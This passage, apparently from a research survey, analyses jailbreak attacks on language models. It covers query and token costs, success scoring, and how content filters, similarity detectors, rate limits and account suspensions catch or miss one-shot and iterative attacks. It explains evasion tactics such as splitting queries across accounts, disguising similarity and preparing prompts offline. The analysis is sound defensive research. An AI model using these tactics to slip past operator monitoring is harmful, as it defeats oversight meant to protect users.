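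Adding everything into one total also obscures how a one-shot attack gets its prompt. When Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised strings on a surrogate and sent them to Qwen3-8B, success reached 15% and then levelled off. More computation on the surrogate brought little more success on the target. (The paper's description of its set-up names Tulu 3 as the surrogate, while the results name the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, so the cost of the search is uncertain.)

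### Tokens and money

Commercial services usually charge by the token, so token counts track an attacker's spending more closely than call counts or FLOPs do. Fang and colleagues plotted success against average tokens per query for the attacks they had reproduced. A "query" in that paper is one harmful request from the test set, which may take several attempts, so the average isn't tokens per target call. PAIR and GTA, a multi-turn method, had high success rates but used far more tokens than most. ReNeLLM, EquaCode and AIR had success rates close to theirs with far fewer tokens.

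The same paper reports that AI agents used an average of 3.86 million tokens per attack to read a paper and write the attack's code. This figure does not measure the tokens needed to run the attack.

Fang and colleagues' main results compare ways of searching on ten targets, without equalising tokens or calls. Attacks that use feedback from the target had the highest average success rate, 60.3%. They succeeded more often than repeated sampling on GPT-4 (71.5% against 45.0%) but less often on the newer GPT-5.1 (26.8% against 50.9%). Sampling's lead on GPT-5.1 comes from two variants of one method, which had success rates of 94% and 90%. Only five of the 30 attacks count as sampling, and the other three must average about 23.5% on GPT-5.1, slightly below the attacks that use feedback.

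Timm and colleagues also measure cost per success, but in dollars instead of calls, and they count a reusable prompt as a success rather than an answer to one request. They put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, where they found none, they report a lower bound. Such a bound can be calculated from failed attempts. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence, so an attacker should expect to test at least about 330 candidates to find one that works. Timm and colleagues estimate that the hardest model costs more than a hundred times as much to jailbreak as the easiest. Other ways of calculating the cost changed the dollar figures but not the order of the models.

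### A discount for extra steps

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* proposes a single score that rewards early success. A failed request scores 0. A successful one scores

1 − 0.2 (*K*/*N*)²,

where *K* is the number of steps after the first and *N* is the maximum number of such steps. Success on the first step scores 1, and success on the last possible step scores 0.8. The average over all requests is the step-discounted success rate. The table shows the ordinary rate followed by the discounted one, on 100 requests from JailbreakBench. PAP sends one prompt per request, so its two rates are equal.

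| Target | GCG, 250 steps | PAIR, 20 steps | PAP, 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 54.0%; 45.3% | 17.0%; 13.6% | 16.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.0%; 39.0% | 31.0%; 24.8% | 25.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 53.0%; 45.1% | 60.0%; 48.0% | 60.8% |

Every PAIR score falls by exactly a fifth, the maximum penalty, which can only happen if every success is counted as occurring on the last step. The paper confirms that PAIR used all 20 iterations in the experiments, although the paper's definition says an attack stops at the first success. The discount therefore reflects the missing stopping rule, not how soon PAIR found a working prompt. If PAIR had stopped after succeeding on its fifth query, the penalty for that request would have been less than 1%.

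For GCG, the score uses the step at which the search found its best string. The published discounts imply that this step came about 85% to 90% of the way through the search, on a root-mean-square average, which seems to conflict with the paper's remark that the best string is often found early. The larger problem is that the penalty is meant for calls a deployed system could detect. GCG runs its steps on the attacker's own copy of the model, so its penalty should be zero.

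Dividing by *N* also makes the penalty depend on the attack's step limit. An attack with a limit of 1,000 steps that succeeds on step 100 loses about 0.2% of its score, while one with a limit of 20 that succeeds on step 20 loses 20%. The first attack makes five times as many calls but receives about a hundredth of the penalty. A tester could therefore improve almost any attack's score by raising its limit.

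The undiscounted columns are more useful. One call with PAP did about as well as 20 iterations of PAIR on Vicuna and Zephyr. On Mistral it did six percentage points worse, but with 100 requests that gap could be chance. The results don't include when PAIR first succeeded, so they can't show whether the 19 iterations after the first were needed.

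## Detection, rate limits and filters

The number of calls to the target matters partly because the operator may notice them. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues count stealth among the advantages of one-shot attacks, and *Beyond Attack Success Rate* penalises extra steps, although that paper does not establish how well any particular detection mechanism works.

The argument is that every query risks being noticed and operators watch for repeated or similar queries, so a single query escapes notice.

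### A simple model

Suppose the operator flags each query with probability *d*, independently of the others. The chance of at least one flag in *n* queries is then

1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ.

If each query independently has a 2% chance of being flagged (*d* = 0.02), the chance of at least one flag is 2.0% for one query, 33.2% for 20 and 86.7% for 100. The formula is the same as for repeated tries, with a flag in place of a success.

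On these figures, a one-shot attacker runs a lower risk only if they want a single answer. One who wants 100 different answers and sends one query for each runs the same 86.7% risk as an iterative attacker who sends 100 queries.

Counting flags per answer gives a fairer comparison. Suppose each query succeeds with probability 0.05, draws a flag with probability 0.02 and otherwise fails. An attacker who sends one query for each of 1,000 requests can expect 50 answers and 20 flags, or 0.4 flags per answer. An attacker who keeps trying each request until either an answer or a flag arrives gets an answer 71% of the time and a flag 29%, which is also 0.4 flags per answer. In this model, iterating draws fewer flags per answer if feedback raises the chance of success by a larger factor than it raises the chance of a flag.

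The measured call counts don't show which mode does better. In the JailbreakBench results from He and colleagues, capping attacks at one call per request instead of 100 reduced the calls TAP needed per success but increased the calls PAIR needed. Assuming the operator flags 2% of calls, the lower cap would cut TAP's flagged calls per successful answer from about 1.1 to 0.12 but raise PAIR's from 2.0 to 2.5. An attacker who needs one particular answer can't move on to an easier request, so these averages may not apply to them.

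### Filters that read the prompt

A filter that checks a message's content can block it the first time anyone sends it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this by calling the success of one-shot attacks against such filters "context-dependent".

*JailbreakRadar* (2025), the published version of Chu, Liu and colleagues' comparison of 17 attacks, tested 16 of them against eight defences. It used 160 harmful questions and nine models, and allowed most of the search methods up to 50 revisions per question. One of the defences, Prompt Guard, is a small classifier trained on a large collection of attacks. Another blocks text with high *perplexity*, meaning that a language model gives it a low probability. The table shows average success rates in per cent.

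| Attack | Source of the prompt | No added defence | Prompt Guard | Perplexity filter | All eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Public template | 62 | 0 | 62 | 0 |
| Combination | Fixed rewriting rule | 28 | 28 | 28 | 6 |
| Zulu | Translation into Zulu | 30 | 29 | 4 | 4 |
| AdvPrompter | Trained generator | 34 | 29 | 34 | 4 |
| Random search | Search that starts from a template | 87 | 0 | 87 | 0 |
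| GCG | Gradient-guided search | 57 | 12 | 9 | 2 |
| PAIR | Rewriting guided by answers | 64 | 56 | 64 | 16 |
| TAP | Tree search guided by answers | 65 | 59 | 65 | 19 |

(The figures for AdvPrompter and GCG cover only the five open models.)

These results suggest that Prompt Guard distinguishes familiar prompts from unfamiliar ones, whether the attack is one-shot or iterative. It cut the success rates of seven attacks to 1% or less, and all seven either are published jailbreaks or start from one. AIM, a one-shot attack that was one of the three most popular prompts on a jailbreak-sharing website, fell to zero. The random search, which is iterative, also fell to zero, probably because it changes only a string attached to a hand-written template and leaves the template in place. Combination and Zulu, which are also one-shot, succeeded almost as often as they did without Prompt Guard.

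Templates may be easier to recognise because they are long. AIM prompts averaged 383 tokens, compared with about 15 for the bare questions and 38 for their Zulu translations.

Chu and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2, an old and mostly English model, and set the filter's limit just above the highest value among their own questions. The filter stopped most of the Zulu prompts, but it would presumably stop harmless questions in Zulu too. A filter strict enough to catch an unfamiliar one-shot prompt may therefore block some ordinary users.

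Some of the successes that PAIR and TAP had despite the filters may have come from questions that needed no jailbreak. Without any jailbreak, the models already answered 42% of the questions on average, from 3% of those about illegal activities to 94% of those that involved hiding the use of AI.

Chu and colleagues appear to have passed finished prompts through the defences instead of letting the attacks search against them, since one of their measures is the share of jailbreak prompts that get past each defence. If so, PAIR and TAP couldn't adjust their prompts in response to the filters. Nasr and colleagues' experiments with tuned attacks suggest that PAIR and TAP might have done better with that feedback. AIM is fixed text and can't improve in this way, so the test probably understates the advantage of feedback.

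Training can make a model act as a filter. Llama 3 answered 39% of the questions when Chu and colleagues asked them directly, but the AIM jailbreak template succeeded on none of them. They suggest that such models recognise the template and refuse any question it contains.

### Unequal risks and unequal costs

The simple model gives every query the same *d*. If query *i* has its own risk *d*ᵢ, the chance of at least one flag is

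1 − (1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂) … (1 − *d*ₙ).

A single query with a 50% chance of being flagged is riskier than 20 queries with a 2% chance each. Using a template that a filter catches 99% of the time is as risky as sending 228 queries with a 2% chance each.

The simple model can also overstate an attacker's risk of being flagged during a long search. Suppose half of all attackers write prompts that the operator flags 4% of the time, and the other half write prompts that it never flags. The average risk is still 2% per query, but the operator flags only 49% of attackers within 100 queries, not the 87% that the formula gives. A filter that misses one prompt will probably miss close variants of it too, so successive queries in a real search are unlikely to be independent.

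Flags also differ from other queries in what they cost the attacker. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, studied attacks that alter an image step by step until a classifier no longer recognises it as forbidden. Earlier work had judged such attacks by their total number of queries. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed

cost = *Q*ₜₒₜₐₗ · *c*₀ + *Q*flagged · *c*flagged,

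where the two *Q*s count all queries and flagged queries, *c*₀ is the small cost of any query, and *c*flagged is the much larger extra cost of a flag, such as a suspended account.

One study used the rules of social media platforms to estimate that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a harmless one. Meta, for example, stopped users from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but let them upload up to 1,000 photos to a single album. One of the attacks tested in the study typically needed 328 queries, and the classifier flagged 244 of them. At a ratio of 1,000, the ordinary cost of all 328 queries is about 0.1% of the attack's total cost.

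The classifier flagged at least half of the queries in every existing attack measured, and 84% in one case. Ranking attacks by total queries can therefore be misleading. One attack on a commercial detector of sexual images needed 225 queries, and the detector flagged 172 of them. A modified version needed more queries, 311, but the detector flagged only 79. If an operator closed each account after seven flags, the first attack would use up about 25 accounts and the second about 12.

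*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) later criticised this work because the low-flag attacks could send millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, which is also expensive. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. Both objections seem right. The second also points to a weakness in the formula, which gives every flag the same weight, although the flag that closes an account harms the attacker far more than the one before it.

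Requiring several flags before acting greatly changes the results of the simple model. With *d* = 0.02 and 100 queries, the chance of at least one flag is 87%, but the chance of at least seven is only 0.4%. If the operator flags half of all queries, the chance of at least seven flags within just 20 queries is 94%. Under a rule like Meta's, an attacker who sends 20 openly harmful queries is much more likely to face action than one who sends 100 well-disguised ones.

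What counts as a flag is less clear for jailbreaks. An iterative attack fails on every call before the last, and many of those failures are refusals. Beyond wasting a call, a refusal hurts the attacker only if the operator records it and acts on it, and people with ordinary questions get refusals too.

The consequences of a flag also depend on the request, and even one query can be serious if it relates to child endangerment. OpenAI warned Chu and colleagues during their experiments that it prohibits any submission related to this subject, whatever the purpose, and that it logs and reports such submissions. The researchers removed the category from their tests.

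### Linking one query to another

If an operator blocks a query but keeps no record of it, the attacker loses that query and can send the next at no greater risk. The attacker's risk grows over a long search only if the operator links the queries to one another.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, developed a way to connect them. Defences until then had mostly judged each input separately. Chen and colleagues noticed that attacks on image classifiers send long series of nearly identical pictures, and built a detector that works as follows:

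1. It stores each user's recent queries, encoded so that images that look alike have similar codes.
2. For each new query, it computes the average distance to the 50 most similar queries in that user's history.
3. It reports an attack if the average falls below a threshold, which Chen and colleagues set so that it would flag 0.1% of ordinary images.

The operator closes an account when it triggers a detection, so the number of detections shows how many accounts an attacker would need. One attack took 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections, and another took 325,200 and triggered 6,377. Both eventually succeeded every time, but the first would require hundreds of accounts and the second thousands. Both triggered about one detection every 51 queries, which is close to the maximum rate for a rule that needs 50 earlier queries.

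Some iterative jailbreaks use far fewer queries than that minimum. In the TAP paper's tests, the attack averaged 16 queries per request on GPT-4o, so a text version of the detector with the same minimum would usually have had too little history to flag anything. An operator could compare each query with fewer earlier ones, but in the image tests this required a lower threshold to keep false alarms at 0.1%, and a lower threshold is easier for an attacker to avoid.

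Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a detector of this kind can't catch an attacker who prepares the input elsewhere and sends it once, and they recommend combining it with a separate defence against such attacks. *AdvQDet* (2024), a later detector for image classifiers, also focuses on attacks that query the target repeatedly. The stealth argument therefore holds against monitoring for similar queries.

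Debenedetti and colleagues call attacks prepared on another model "perfectly stealthy" because they make no flagged queries to the target, though such attacks have limited success. This is true of the preparation, but the attacker must still send the finished input to the target, where the filter can flag it.

Similarity is probably weaker evidence of an attack in text than in images. In the library example, Ana's rephrased and repeated requests would look much like a small search. A company that runs thousands of invoices through the same prompt would look even more suspicious. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a service that handles a hundred million messages a day would produce 100,000 false alarms. Chen and colleagues accept that a lower rate may be necessary in practice. A chatbot operator would therefore also want other evidence, such as what the messages ask for and how often the model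 refuses.

Detection also depends on how the operator groups queries. Zhou and colleagues suggest that methods like PAIR reduce the risk of detection by keeping each line of refinement short. This could help against a monitor that checks for repetition within a line. But PAIR can send 90 queries for one request, and a monitor that groups queries by account could compare all of them.

Attackers can respond by varying their queries or using more accounts. Chen and colleagues tested an attacker who disguised the similarity between images, and one of the attacks still triggered at least a hundred detections on average with every disguise they tried. Using several accounts is harder to counter, because each account has a shorter history. The operator could compare queries across all accounts, but would then have to search a far larger record, store more private text, and handle more accidental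 matches between unrelated users.

Comparison across accounts would also expose some one-shot attacks. If a thousand people each send the same public template once, the operator receives a thousand similar messages. The simple model then applies to the template instead of the attacker. With *d* = 0.02, the first flag comes on average at the 50th use, and the operator can then block the template for everyone. Reusing a prompt spreads the effort of finding it over more attacks, but it also makes the operator more likely to notice the prompt.

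### Rate limits, suspensions and patches

Commercial providers impose quotas and rate limits. They may also warn, restrict or suspend users who repeatedly send adversarial queries, according to He and colleagues, who cite 2026 documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Exact thresholds are harder to find. Debenedetti and colleagues note that social media platforms and app stores publish few details of their filtering, probably because attackers could use them.

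Rate limits have no effect on a single query and little on a short search. Twitter limited users to 2,400 posts a day. If a chatbot had the same limit, spread evenly over the day, TAP's 16 calls would take about ten minutes and PAIR's maximum of 90 would take less than an hour. A random search of 10,000 queries would take just over four days, and Bleichenbacher's million queries would take more than a year. Limits on bursts affect parallel attacks most. Rate limits don't apply to GCG while it runs on the attacker's own copy of a model.

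Warnings and suspensions depend on accumulated flags, so they mainly threaten attackers who draw many flags on one account, including one-shot attackers with a long list of requests. Measures that make an attack need more queries also make it more likely to be flagged. In Kaneko and Baldwin's attacks, for instance, withholding log-probabilities raised the number of queries needed from about 100 to about 1,000. If each query had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag would have risen from 10% to 63%.

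Patches are most effective against fixed prompts, such as the GPT-5.6 jailbreak that OpenAI's further fixes stopped completely. In an older test, Chu and colleagues repeated their black-box attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks from January to August 2024. In February, OpenAI switched GPT-3.5 to a newer version, and every attack except PAIR became less successful. The public templates and most of the fixed disguises largely stopped working, while PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzzer held up relatively well. GPT-4 stayed on the same version throughout, and its results changed little. OpenAI may not have aimed the GPT-3.5 update at these prompts, but any such change does less harm to an attack that writes new prompts for each target.

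The table shows how each measure affects three kinds of attack. Its entries are inferences from how the measures work and from the results above, because no study has tested all the measures together on a deployed chatbot.

| Measure | New prompt, sent once | Public template, sent once | Many queries for one request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | Works if the prompt resembles known attacks or the harmful request is recognisable | Usually works | Checks every query, but may give the attacker feedback |
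| Patch for a known jailbreak | Little effect | Strong effect | Strong effect if the search starts from that jailbreak |
| Rate limit | No effect | No effect | Slows long searches |
| Similarity check within an account | No effect | No effect unless the attacker reuses the template | Can detect the search once the history is long enough |
| Similarity check across accounts | No effect until others use the prompt | Can detect widespread use | Can connect a search split between accounts |
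| Suspension after repeated flags | Matters only over many requests | Matters only over many requests | Strong effect if the operator flags most queries |

Enforcement can give an iterative attacker useful information. A filter that blocks one wording and passes another shows the attacker which change helped, and an immediate ban shows which query was detected. Chen and colleagues suggest that operators wait for a random number of further queries before closing an account, so that the attacker can't tell which query led to the ban. But one of those extra queries may succeed.
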